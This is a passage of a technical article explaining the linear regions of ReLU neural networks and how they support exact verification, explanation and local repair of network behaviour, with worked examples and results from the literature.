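# Linear regions of neural networks as an exact test of whether two inputs are computed the same way

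## What a linear region is, and what it means for two inputs to share one

A linear region of a neural network is a set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function, Ax + b, with a fixed matrix A and vector b. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common kind of artificial neuron, divide their input space into finitely many such regions. Theorists have studied these regions since about 2013, mostly to count them. The regions also matter to anyone who tests a network and wants to know which untested inputs the results apply to.

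A tester can run a network on only a limited number of inputs. If a check succeeds on an input x, the usual argument for extending the result to an untested input x′ is that the network computes both in the same way. Nearly every reading of "in the same way" is a matter of degree. Two inputs can lie close together or produce similar activity inside the network, and the tester has to judge how much similarity is enough. The tester doesn't need to make this judgement with linear regions, because the network applies the same multiplications and additions, with the same constants, to all inputs in a region.

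### How a ReLU network reduces to one affine function

A neuron in such a network multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies the function max(0, z) to the sum z. Positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. A ReLU network has no other nonlinear step. According to Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Hahnloser and colleagues proposed the function in 2000, and Nair and Hinton first applied it to neural networks in 2010. A year later Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, reported that it performed as well as or better than the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, and that it produces representations with true zeros. The zeros matter here because a neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to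 the layers after it, whereas a smooth neuron would still contribute a small amount.

W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases of the first hidden layer, W₂ and b₂ are those of the second, and so on. The first layer turns the input x into h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), with the maximum taken entry by entry. A neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. The activation pattern of an input is a string with one digit per neuron, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

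Now take a single input and its pattern. Form a diagonal matrix D₁ that has a 1 for every first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Multiplying by D₁ keeps the positive sums and erases the others, which is exactly what the maximum did for this input. Hence h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁), and the same replacement works in the second layer with a matrix D₂. For a network with two hidden layers and a final affine step, the result is

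f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

No maximum remains in this expression, and multiplying it out gives Ax + b with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on the input only through its activation pattern, so every input in the region has the same A and b. Any two inputs x and x′ in the region therefore satisfy f(x′) − f(x) = A(x′ − x) exactly, apart from computer rounding error. The same holds for deeper networks, where each extra layer adds one D and one W to the product. Huchette and colleagues give the general formula.

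A small network makes this concrete. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use one with two hidden layers of three neurons each and all biases equal to zero. An input to it is a pair of numbers, so in this example x and y are the two coordinates of one input. Number the neurons from 1 to 6 and write n₁ to n₆ for their outputs:

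| Layer | Outputs |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | n₁ = max(0, x), n₂ = max(0, y), n₃ = max(0, −y) |
| Second hidden layer | n₄ = max(0, −n₁ + n₂ − n₃), n₅ = max(0, n₂), n₆ = max(0, n₃) |
| Final step | f(x, y) = n₄ − n₅ + n₆ |

The network computes f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)). For the input (1, 3) the six neurons output 1, 3, 0, 2, 3 and 0, so the pattern is 110110 and the network's output is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. For the input (2, 5) they output 2, 5, 0, 3, 5 and 0, which is the same pattern, and the network's output is −2. Whenever the pattern is 110110, neuron 4 outputs y − x, neuron 5 outputs y, and neurons 3 and 6 output zero, so the network outputs (y − x) − y = −x. In matrix terms, D₁ and D₂ both have the diagonal (1, 1, 0), A is the row (−1, 0) and b is zero.

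The two inputs share a computation but have different outputs. If the tester checks that the output stays above −1.5, then (1, 3) passes and (2, 5) fails, although both lie in the same region. So a result for x does not always hold for x′. The network applies exactly the same function, −x, to both inputs, but the tester still has to examine what that function does across the region.

### Why activation regions are convex

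Each digit of a pattern imposes a linear inequality on the input. For the pattern 110110, the first layer requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0. Given those three conditions, the second layer requires y − x > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Removing the redundant conditions leaves 0 < x < y, a wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, present the general argument as an induction on depth. The sum that enters a first-layer neuron is an affine function of the input, so requiring the neuron to be on (or off) confines the input to one side of a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. Once the on/off state of every first-layer neuron is fixed, the outputs of that layer are also affine functions of the input. The sums that enter the second layer are then affine too, so fixing the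 state of a second-layer neuron again confines the input to one side of a hyperplane. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. An activation region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, at most one for each neuron, which makes it convex.

Because the set of inputs that share a pattern is convex, every point on the straight line between two such inputs has that pattern too, so a tester knows which affine function applies there without running those points. Hanin and Rolnick prove convexity for any activation function made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves the same and describes each region by 2N linear inequalities for N hidden neurons. Each neuron contributes two inequalities because a straight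 piece of a general activation function can have two ends, while a piece of the ReLU has only one, at zero.

A neuron in a later layer makes a flat cut only within each region of the earlier layers. In the example, neuron 4 switches where −n₁ + n₂ − n₃ equals zero. This happens along the horizontal axis to the left of the vertical axis, where neuron 1 is off, and along the diagonal y = x to the right, where neuron 1 is on. The boundary of neuron 4 therefore bends where it meets the boundary of neuron 1. Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes" and show that, leaving aside exceptional choices of weights, they can bend only where they meet the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

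Papers use different conventions for inputs that lie exactly on a boundary. Stargalla and colleagues count a neuron as off when its sum is exactly zero, so every input has a pattern. Hanin and Rolnick use strict inequalities, so boundary inputs belong to no region. The choice doesn't affect the network's output, because a ReLU network is continuous and the affine functions on the two sides of a boundary agree along it.

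### Six definitions of a linear region

Researchers first studied linear regions to understand what networks can express, and in particular why depth helps, rather than to compare inputs. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the number of linear regions as a measure of a model's flexibility. They built on a 2013 result, from a group that included Pascanu, that a deep ReLU network can separate its input space into exponentially more regions than a shallow network with the same number of neurons. As an illustration, they trained two networks to separate two classes of points, one with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and the other with two layers of 10. The deeper network followed the true dividing line more accurately and used more linear pieces to do it. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive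 Power of Deep Neural Networks*, counted activation patterns to measure how far a network departs from a linear function.

Researchers who want to measure expressive power care about the function that the network computes, so it is natural for them to define a region by the function alone. Others found it easier to work with patterns. "Linear region" therefore has several meanings in the literature. Stargalla and colleagues sort them into six definitions and show that no two are equivalent. The table lists the definitions and the number of regions each one gives for the example network. "Full-dimensional" means that the set has nonzero volume, or in this case nonzero area.

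| Name | What makes up one region | Depends on | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern | The network | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region that is full-dimensional | The network | 5 |
| Convex region | One full-dimensional piece of a division into convex polyhedra that fit together face to face, with the function affine on each piece and as few pieces as possible | The function | 4 |
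| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | The function | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which the function is affine | The function | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible full-dimensional set on which the function is affine, connected or not | The function | 3 |

The counts never increase from the top of the table to the bottom. The last three are all 3 only because the example is small. Stargalla and colleagues give another function of two variables with 9 open connected regions, 8 closed connected regions and 7 affine regions.

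To see where 7, 5, 4 and 3 come from, it helps to write out every pattern that the example network can produce, going anticlockwise around the origin from the upper left:

| Pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 110010 | 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 110110 | 0 < x < y | −x |

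Six neurons could form 64 patterns, but only seven occur here. Two of them, 000000 and 100000, belong to the two halves of the horizontal axis, which have no area, so there are five proper activation regions. Only three affine functions appear on these regions: 0, −y and −x. The function −y applies on the lower half of the plane and on the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. Together these form a connected set, but it spans 225 degrees around the origin, so it is not convex. A division into convex pieces must split it in two, which gives four pieces in total.

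The cut could follow the negative vertical axis or a ray from the origin that leans somewhat to either side of it. Two inputs near that axis can therefore share a convex region under one division but not under another, and the function does not determine which division to use. This ambiguity is harmless when counting regions, because only the minimum number matters, but it is a serious defect when comparing inputs.

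A closed connected region can extend into the middle of another one. The functions 0 and −y agree on the right half of the horizontal axis, where y is zero. The closed connected region of the function 0 therefore includes the upper left quadrant and, attached to it, this half of the axis, which runs through the middle of the region of −y. The input (2, 0) belongs to both regions. Stargalla and colleagues point to a mistake caused by such details in an algorithm that Wang published in 2022, which was meant to find closed connected regions by merging neighbouring activation regions. This does not work in general, because a closed connected region is not always a union of activation regions with their boundaries included.

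### Same pattern, same function

Inputs with the same activation pattern have the same affine function, as the collapse to Ax + b shows. Inputs with different patterns can also have the same affine function, and the patterns 001001, 101001 and 110010 in the example show two ways this can happen.

The patterns 001001 and 101001, which correspond to the left and right halves of the lower half-plane, differ only in neuron 1. That neuron's only nonzero outgoing weight leads to neuron 4. Neuron 4 is off in both regions, so the difference in neuron 1 has no effect on the output.

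The wedge, which has pattern 110010, and the lower half-plane both compute −y, but through different neurons. In the lower half-plane, the value −y comes from neuron 3, passes through neuron 6 and is added to the final sum. In the wedge, the value y comes from neuron 2, passes through neuron 5 and is subtracted. The inputs (2, −1) and (2, 1) therefore give outputs of 1 and −1 by different routes. Setting the output of neuron 5 to zero changes the output for (2, 1) to 0 but leaves the output for (2, −1) at 1. An experimenter who had studied only (2, −1) and concluded that neuron 5 plays no part would be wrong about (2, 1).

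Whether "same computation" should mean a shared affine function or a shared activation pattern depends on what the tester wants to carry over from one input to the other. A shared affine function is enough for claims about outputs alone, such as a bound on a score or the effect of a small input change on the output. Claims about the inside of the network, such as which neurons contributed, what a given neuron outputs, or what would happen after a deletion, require a shared pattern. A shared pattern supports both kinds of claim, which is a good reason to reserve the name for it, although it sometimes separates inputs unnecessarily, as with 001001 and 101001.

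In most networks, it is probably rare for two different activation patterns to give the same matrix A. Such coincidences arise easily in the example because its weights are all 0, 1 or −1, but Hanin and Rolnick prove that they are exceptional. Their argument starts from a formula for the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input coordinate. For a network with one output, the gradient is the matrix A. Each entry is a sum over the paths from that input coordinate to the output along which every neuron is on, and each of these paths contributes the product of its weights. If two different patterns gave the same gradient, a certain sum of products of weights would have to equal zero. This is a polynomial equation in the weights, and its solutions fill no volume in the space of all possible weights. There are only finitely many such equations, so weights drawn at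 random from a continuous distribution will satisfy none of them.

The theorem requires both patterns to leave at least one neuron on in every layer. If a whole layer is off, nothing from the input reaches the output, and many activation regions merge into one on which the function is constant. This can happen with ordinary weights. The theorem also may not apply to networks that engineers have pruned or rounded after training, because weights that are exactly zero or limited to a few values are the kind of exception it excludes.

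Activation patterns also depend on the particular network, whereas affine regions depend only on the function it computes. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute z as max(0, z) − max(0, −z). Its pattern changes at zero, although the function is affine everywhere and a network with no hidden neurons could compute it. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore divide the same inputs differently. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show that whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of weights and biases that can be recovered from the function, up to reordering the neurons within a layer and rescaling them by positive factors. Neither operation moves a region boundary, so for those networks the function determines the activation regions. They also construct an open set of networks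 for which this fails, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the function. A tester who replaces a network with an equivalent one should therefore record the patterns again.

Activation regions can also separate inputs that later layers process in exactly the same way. Montúfar and colleagues observe that a layer can map different inputs to the same values, which makes everything later in the network identical for those inputs. They compare this to folding the input space. For example, if the next layer receives only the sum of max(0, z) and max(0, −z), which is the absolute value of z, then the inputs 3 and −3 must lead to equal outputs. Their activation patterns still differ, because different neurons are on in the folding layer.

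### Why the activation region is the practical choice

To check whether x and x′ share an activation region, the tester runs the network once on each input and compares which neurons are on. If regions are defined by affine functions, the tester has to compute A and b for both inputs and check whether they are equal, which rounding errors can obscure. The connected definitions also require a search for a path between the inputs along which the function never changes. For convex regions, someone has to choose a division first. Counting the regions is intractable in general under all six definitions, but comparing two inputs does not require a count.

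The word "region" on its own will therefore mean an activation region. This is close to the usage in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), which treats these convex sets as the "atoms" from which to build explanations of a network. If the two strings match, the same neurons compute one affine function at x, x′ and every point between them. A mismatch does not rule out a shared affine function. In the example, the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, −1) have different patterns, but the network outputs −y for both.

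## How to prove a property for the whole region around a tested input

Inputs in the same region share an affine function but can still get different results on a check, so to extend a result to the whole region, the tester has to find the function's worst value there. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find that value exactly because the function is affine and the region has flat sides.

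A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show every step. Its neurons output

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The desired output has the score h₁ + 0.5, and its only rival has the score 2h₂. The output margin is the desired score minus the rival's, m = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5, so the desired output wins whenever m is positive.

### From one test run to a linear program

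The tester first runs the network on an input, say (1, 0.2), and records the pattern. The two neurons receive sums of 0.8 and 0.2. Both are positive, so the pattern is 11, and the input passes with a margin of 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

The next step is to find the affine function. With both neurons on, the maxima drop out and the margin becomes

m = (x₁ − x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5 = −x₁ − 3x₂ + 2.5.

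In a larger network, the tester can compute A with ordinary deep-learning software instead of multiplying the weight matrices together. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that A is the network's Jacobian, the table whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. The tester can then calculate b = f(x) − Ax. In the example, the margin changes at rates of −1 and −3, so Ax is −1.6 at the tested input and b is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5.

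The tester then writes down the region's inequalities, which here are x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0. Neurons in deeper layers receive the outputs of other neurons, so their conditions have to be rewritten in terms of the input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, do this using the sum z that enters each neuron at the tested input x and the gradient g of that sum. At any other input x′ in the region, the sum equals z + g·(x′ − x), which must be at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off. Most of these inequalities may be redundant. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, found that the regions they studied in an aircraft-advisory network with 125 hidden neurons needed only 3.28 inequalities each on average.

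The input (2, 1) has sums 1 and 2, so it has the same pattern as (1, 0.2), 11, and the same affine map applies to both. But its margin is −2 − 3 + 2.5 = −2.5, so the network gives it the rival label.

A linear program finds the smallest (or largest) value of a linear expression, subject to a list of linear inequalities. The inequalities define a shape with flat sides, and the expression falls steadily in one direction across it. If there is a lowest value and the shape has corners, the expression reaches that value at a corner. Solvers can find that corner without listing all the corners, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of inequalities.

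On the example's region as it stands, the margin has no lowest value. The region is an infinite wedge, and along the line x₂ = 0 the margin is 2.5 − x₁, which falls without limit. So the tester has to say which inputs matter. If both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, the wedge shrinks to a triangle:

| Corner | Margin |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | −1.5 |

The minimum margin is −1.5, at the corner (1, 1), so the desired output is not the highest everywhere in the region. This corner lies on the boundary of neuron 1, which the solver includes because its constraints use "at least" rather than "greater than". But the network is continuous, so the margin is almost as low just inside the region. At (1, 0.99), for example, it is −1.47.

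Suppose the tester only needs the result for inputs with x₂ at most 0.4. Adding this inequality makes the corners (1, 0), (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0.4), with margins of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The minimum is now 0.3, so the desired output exceeds its rival for every input in this part of the region, tested or not. A reader can check this without a solver: x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at most 0.4, so m is at least −1 − 3 × 0.4 + 2.5 = 0.3. Whenever a linear program has a finite minimum, a weighted sum of its inequalities proves that minimum in the same way, and solvers normally return the weights with the answer. A network with ten outputs needs nine such programs, one for each rival.

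The cap of 0.4 was a guess. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) avoid guessing by adding the output condition itself, which is x₁ + 3x₂ < 2.5 in the example, to the region's inequalities. The resulting set is still convex, and by construction the network gives the desired output everywhere in it. It covers 62.5% of the triangle, compared with 32% for the cap at 0.4. Sometimes no extra condition is necessary. In one region of a small network that Gopinath and colleagues use as an illustration, the margin is x₁ − x₂, which one of the region's own inequalities already requires to be positive.

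To check whether a proof covers a new input, the tester runs the network on it, compares its pattern with the recorded one and checks any added inequalities. The input (0.9, 0.3) has the pattern 11 and its second coordinate is below 0.4, so the proof covers it. The input (0.5, 0.3) has the pattern 10, so the proof doesn't cover it, even though its margin is 0.7.

This membership test is of limited use, because running the new input already gives its output. The proof still covers inputs before anyone runs them, and it gives the tester a set to compare with the range of inputs expected in use. When the patterns match, findings that a single run doesn't provide, such as the effect of deleting a neuron, also carry over to the new input.

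### What test runs alone can prove

A tester can cover a small neighbourhood without a linear program. The distance from the tested input to the surface where a neuron's sum reaches zero is |z| divided by the length of g. Lee and colleagues show that the smallest such distance is the radius of the largest ball around the input that fits inside the region. At (1, 0.2) the two distances are 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57 and 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14, so every input within 0.14 of this input has the same pattern. Over that distance the margin can fall from 0.9 by at most 0.14 × √10, or about 0.45, so it stays positive throughout the ball. Lee and colleagues also build a version of this distance into the training objective to enlarge the regions around the training data.

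If several tested inputs lie in one region and all have positive margins, the desired output wins on their whole convex hull, which is the set of all their mixtures with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For two inputs x and x′, a mixture has the form λx + (1 − λ)x′ with λ between 0 and 1. The region is convex, so it contains the mixture. The margin is affine on the region, so the mixture's margin is λm(x) + (1 − λ)m(x′), which is positive when m(x) and m(x′) are. The same argument works for any number of inputs. In the example, (1, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.5) all have the pattern 11 and have margins of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The desired output wins on the whole triangle between them, and the margin at its centre is their average, 0.53. The tester needs only the patterns and outputs from the three runs, and doesn't have to compute A, b or the region's inequalities.

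The rule also holds for several linear conditions at once, and more generally for any condition that describes a convex set of outputs. It can fail for the condition "output 1 does not win". Suppose one input gives the scores (1, 2, −3) and another in the same region gives (1, −3, 2). Output 1 loses both times, but halfway between the two inputs the scores are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and output 1 wins.

The convex-hull rule covers very little in high dimensions. Two points span a line segment, three span a triangle, and k points span a figure of at most k − 1 dimensions. With d input coordinates, fewer than d + 1 points enclose no volume, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in their hull. For greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784, so the tester would need at least 785 images from a single region to enclose any volume. In large networks, that many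 inputs rarely share a region.

The tester could choose the points deliberately. Lee and colleagues move each of the tested input's d coordinates up and down by ε, which gives 2d points. If all of these points have the original pattern, the network is affine on the whole diamond-shaped set with these points as corners, and any linear condition that holds at all of them holds throughout the set. A 28 × 28 image takes 1,568 runs, which is feasible. However, the diamond fills only 1/d! of the cube in which each coordinate can vary by ε independently. That is half of the square in two dimensions, but less than one part in 10¹⁹⁰⁰ of the cube in 784 dimensions. Checking the cube in the same way would require running the network on all 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A linear program can describe the cube with two inequalities per coordinate, so it remains the practical tool.

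### Which conclusions carry over

| Conclusion about a tested input | What extends it to other inputs in the region |
|---|---|
| The affine map, the sensitivity of each output to each coordinate, and which neurons are on | The shared pattern alone |
| A linear condition on the outputs, such as a positive margin | A linear program over the relevant part of the region, or the convex-hull rule |
| The output is correct in the world | Nothing about the region; the tester needs outside evidence |

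The sensitivities in the first row apply to changes that keep the input inside the region. In the example, raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.3 as long as the pattern stays 11. If a change turns a neuron off, the network computes a different function.

A linear program could prove that a network labels every image in some part of a region "coat", but not that those images show coats. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) includes a network that sorts pictures of clothing into coats and pullovers. One of its regions contains 3,932 coats and 3,942 pullovers, more than 98% of the training images. The network labels 89.4% of them correctly, so the region's single affine function mislabels more than 800. The average of two correctly labelled coat images in this region is a blurred overlay that the network must also label "coat", whatever a person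 would see in it.

In some applications, the specification defines the correct output for given inputs. For example, an aircraft-advisory network may have to advise "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A proof shows that the network follows this rule throughout the region, but the people who wrote the rule remain responsible for whether it is a good one.

### Exact explanations

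The matrix A can also explain an output. In the example, x₂ counts against the desired output three times as heavily as x₁ for every input with the pattern 11. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* uses this idea in a method called OpenBox and compares it with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. The comparison used 600 test images from each of two clothing tasks and networks with ten hidden neurons. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, and the differences were large for coats and pullovers. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the image and its nearest neighbour identical explanations.

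In the same comparison, zeroing the pixels that OpenBox ranked highest changed the network's predictions more than zeroing the pixels that LIME ranked highest. The algebra doesn't guarantee this result, because zeroing pixels can move an image into another region, where A no longer applies.

An exact explanation can still be hard to read. With ordinary training, the weights for coats and pullovers looked cluttered. They became legible when training also forced the network's weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, which lowered test accuracy only from 86.8% to 86.7%.

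A larger difficulty is that an explanation that is exactly right for one case may apply to hardly any others. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 160 hidden neurons on credit data from the scoring company FICO. The roughly 7,900 training cases fell into 7,423 regions, and 98.2% of those regions contained either a single case or cases with only one outcome.

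The same group had more success with a network of only ten hidden neurons that predicts defaults on home loans. Its training data occupied 62 regions, which the group merged into three, fitting a new linear model to each. On test data, the area under the ROC curve rose slightly, from 0.8316 to 0.8388. This area is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The three models are easier to inspect, but they no longer describe the original network exactly.

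### Repairs confined to one region

If the linear program finds a fault, the engineer may want to correct it without affecting the network's behavior elsewhere. Changing a weight can alter the outputs for inputs far from the faulty one. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the existing weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that acts almost only on the faulty region.

In the two-neuron example, suppose that the engineer wants a margin of at least 0.1 on the whole triangle. The corner (1, 1) has a margin of −1.5, so the patch must add at least 1.6 there. One affine patch that does no more than necessary is

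p = 1.6(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The patch adds 1.6 at (1, 1) and nothing at the other two corners, so the margins at the three corners become 0.1, 1.5 and 0.5. By the corner argument, the margin is now at least 0.1 on the whole triangle. REASSURE finds such patches with a linear program that minimises the largest change the patch makes anywhere in the region.

On its own, p would also change outputs outside the triangle. Fu and Li confine it with a function s, itself made of ReLUs, that equals 1 on the region and drops to 0 a short distance outside. They add to the network

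max(0, p + Ks − K) − max(0, −p + Ks − K),

where K is at least as large as |p| can be for any allowed input. Inside the region s is 1, the two K terms cancel, and the expression equals p. Where s is 0, neither maximum can exceed zero and the patch adds nothing. Fu and Li prove that if s drops steeply enough, outputs stay the same on all regions that don't touch the repaired one, and neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it.

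Because the repair is confined so precisely to one region, it doesn't fix faults in neighbouring regions. The input (1, 0.9) is in the patched triangle, and its margin rises from −1.2 to 0.24. The nearby input (0.9, 1) has neuron 1 off, so it is in a neighbouring region that has its own fault. Its margin stays at −1.3 when s drops steeply, and the engineer has to patch that region separately.

Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified test images in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. On the 10,000-image test set, that is a gain of 100 images, the same as the number repaired. The repair did no visible harm, but it didn't noticeably help with other misclassified images either. Fine-tuning on the same 100 images reduced accuracy to 81.9%, while retraining with the original data also reached 99.0%.

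Repairing whole regions made more sense in a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. Fu and Li listed 87 regions that violated the rule about an intruder from the left and repaired all of them in about 2.5 seconds. None of the 79 correct regions they checked under the mirror-image rule became faulty, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. An earlier method by Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired all 87 regions but reduced accuracy to 85.6%. Fu and Li's patches added about 5,700 parameters, an average of 66 per region, to a network that had about 3,000.

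Repaired outputs can meet a constraint and still be bad in other respects. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE satisfied the constraints in the repaired regions of robot controllers but made the controllers perform significantly worse there. The paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison isn't neutral. The criticism is still plausible, because the linear program minimises the size of the change and doesn't account for how well the device works.

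Repair by changing existing weights is a harder problem in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a network satisfy linear conditions on a whole set of inputs. Even if the new values must come from a finite grid, the best upper bound in the paper on the problem's complexity is one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. REASSURE runs in polynomial time because it can add neurons and starts from a list of faulty regions. *WARP* (2026) provably repairs transformers by changing the weights of one layer, but its guarantee covers each repaired sample rather than a region around it.

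### Rounding

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The input (0.9, 0.1) in the two-neuron network lies on the boundary of neuron 2, where x₁ + x₂ − 1 is zero. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.9 + 0.1) − 1 gives 0, but (0.9 − 1) + 0.1 gives about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The recorded pattern is therefore 10 with the first order of additions and 11 with the second. The output hardly changes, because the network is continuous. Rounding matters more when a proven margin is close to zero or when errors accumulate over many layers.

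Rounding affects the proof as well as the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that verifiers, the programs that prove such properties, also use floating-point arithmetic, and that rounding errors can invalidate their guarantees. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), even an exact verifier would prove properties only of the theoretical network, while the deployed network's results depend on the order in which its hardware and software add numbers. An attacker could exploit this by designing a network that misbehaves only in one deployment environment.

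To guard against ordinary rounding errors, the tester can require the minimum margin to exceed a tolerance instead of zero, and can treat inputs very close to a boundary as outside the region. The distance to a boundary is |z| divided by the length of g. A tolerance does not protect against a network built to exploit rounding errors. To cover that case, the proof must model the deployed system's arithmetic, or the network must use quantized arithmetic, which removes the floating-point problem.

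## How many regions a network has

A linear program proves a property for one region, so covering a whole input space this way requires a proof for every region in it. Researchers have studied the largest number of regions that any choice of weights could produce in a network of a given shape, how many regions a network with random or trained weights usually has, and how hard it is to count the regions of one particular network. Even for a network of 96 neurons with two inputs, the largest possible number is thousands of times the usual one.

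### The maximum for one hidden layer

In a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, so the maximum number of regions is the most pieces that m hyperplanes can cut n-dimensional space into. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. One line makes two pieces, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line can cross the other two at different points, which divide it into three segments. Each segment splits an existing piece in two, so the third line adds three pieces, for a total of seven.

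The same step works in any dimension. Let R(m, n) be the number of pieces. The first m − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one, which is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, into R(m − 1, n − 1) parts, and each part splits one existing piece. Hence

R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1).

The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m:

R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n).

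For three lines in a plane, the formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. It assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Three lines through a single point make only six regions. Montúfar and colleagues credit the result to Zaslavsky (1975) and note that any arrangement outside general position has fewer regions.

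A network with n inputs and one layer of m ReLU neurons has at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, counting one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons that occurs. With two inputs and three neurons, this sum is 7, so at least one of the eight possible patterns never occurs. For example, neurons that output max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, 1 − x − y) cannot all be off, because x and y would both have to be at most zero while x + y was at least 1. With three or more inputs, three hyperplanes in general position produce all eight patterns. In general, the sum equals 2ᵐ when the network has at least as many inputs as neurons. When it has far more neurons than inputs, the last term dominates and the sum is close to mⁿ/n!.

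### How depth multiplies regions

With a single input, the formula gives m + 1, so one layer of 20 neurons can divide a line into at most 21 pieces. The same 20 neurons can do much more if they form ten layers of two. Let each layer compute the tent map

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. It folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. The next layer applies t to the result, with the factors 2 and −4 included in its weights. Since t(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 on each half of the input, t(t(x)) rises and falls twice and has four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024.

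Each piece is also a separate activation region. The second neuron in a layer is on when the value that reaches the layer is above 1/2, so the on/off states of the ten second neurons form a string of ten binary digits, and no two pieces have the same string. Two inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by 0.001 are never in the same region. Proving a property for one region of this network covers less than a thousandth of the interval.

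Huchette and colleagues work through a similar network with four neurons per layer, which has 4ᴸ pieces after L layers. They credit Montúfar and colleagues with the general version, in which n neurons per layer give nᴸ pieces.

### Bounds for deep networks with several inputs

To extend the folding to n₀ inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide the neurons of each layer into n₀ equal groups and let each group fold one coordinate. If layer l has n_l neurons, each group can fold its coordinate into ⌊n_l/n₀⌋ segments, where the brackets mean rounding down. The layer then lays ⌊n_l/n₀⌋ raised to the power n₀ blocks of its input space on top of one another, and any cut that a later layer makes appears in every block. The last layer makes as many cuts as a single layer can. For some choice of weights, the network therefore has at least

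(⌊n₁/n₀⌋ · ⌊n₂/n₀⌋ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋)^n₀ · [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

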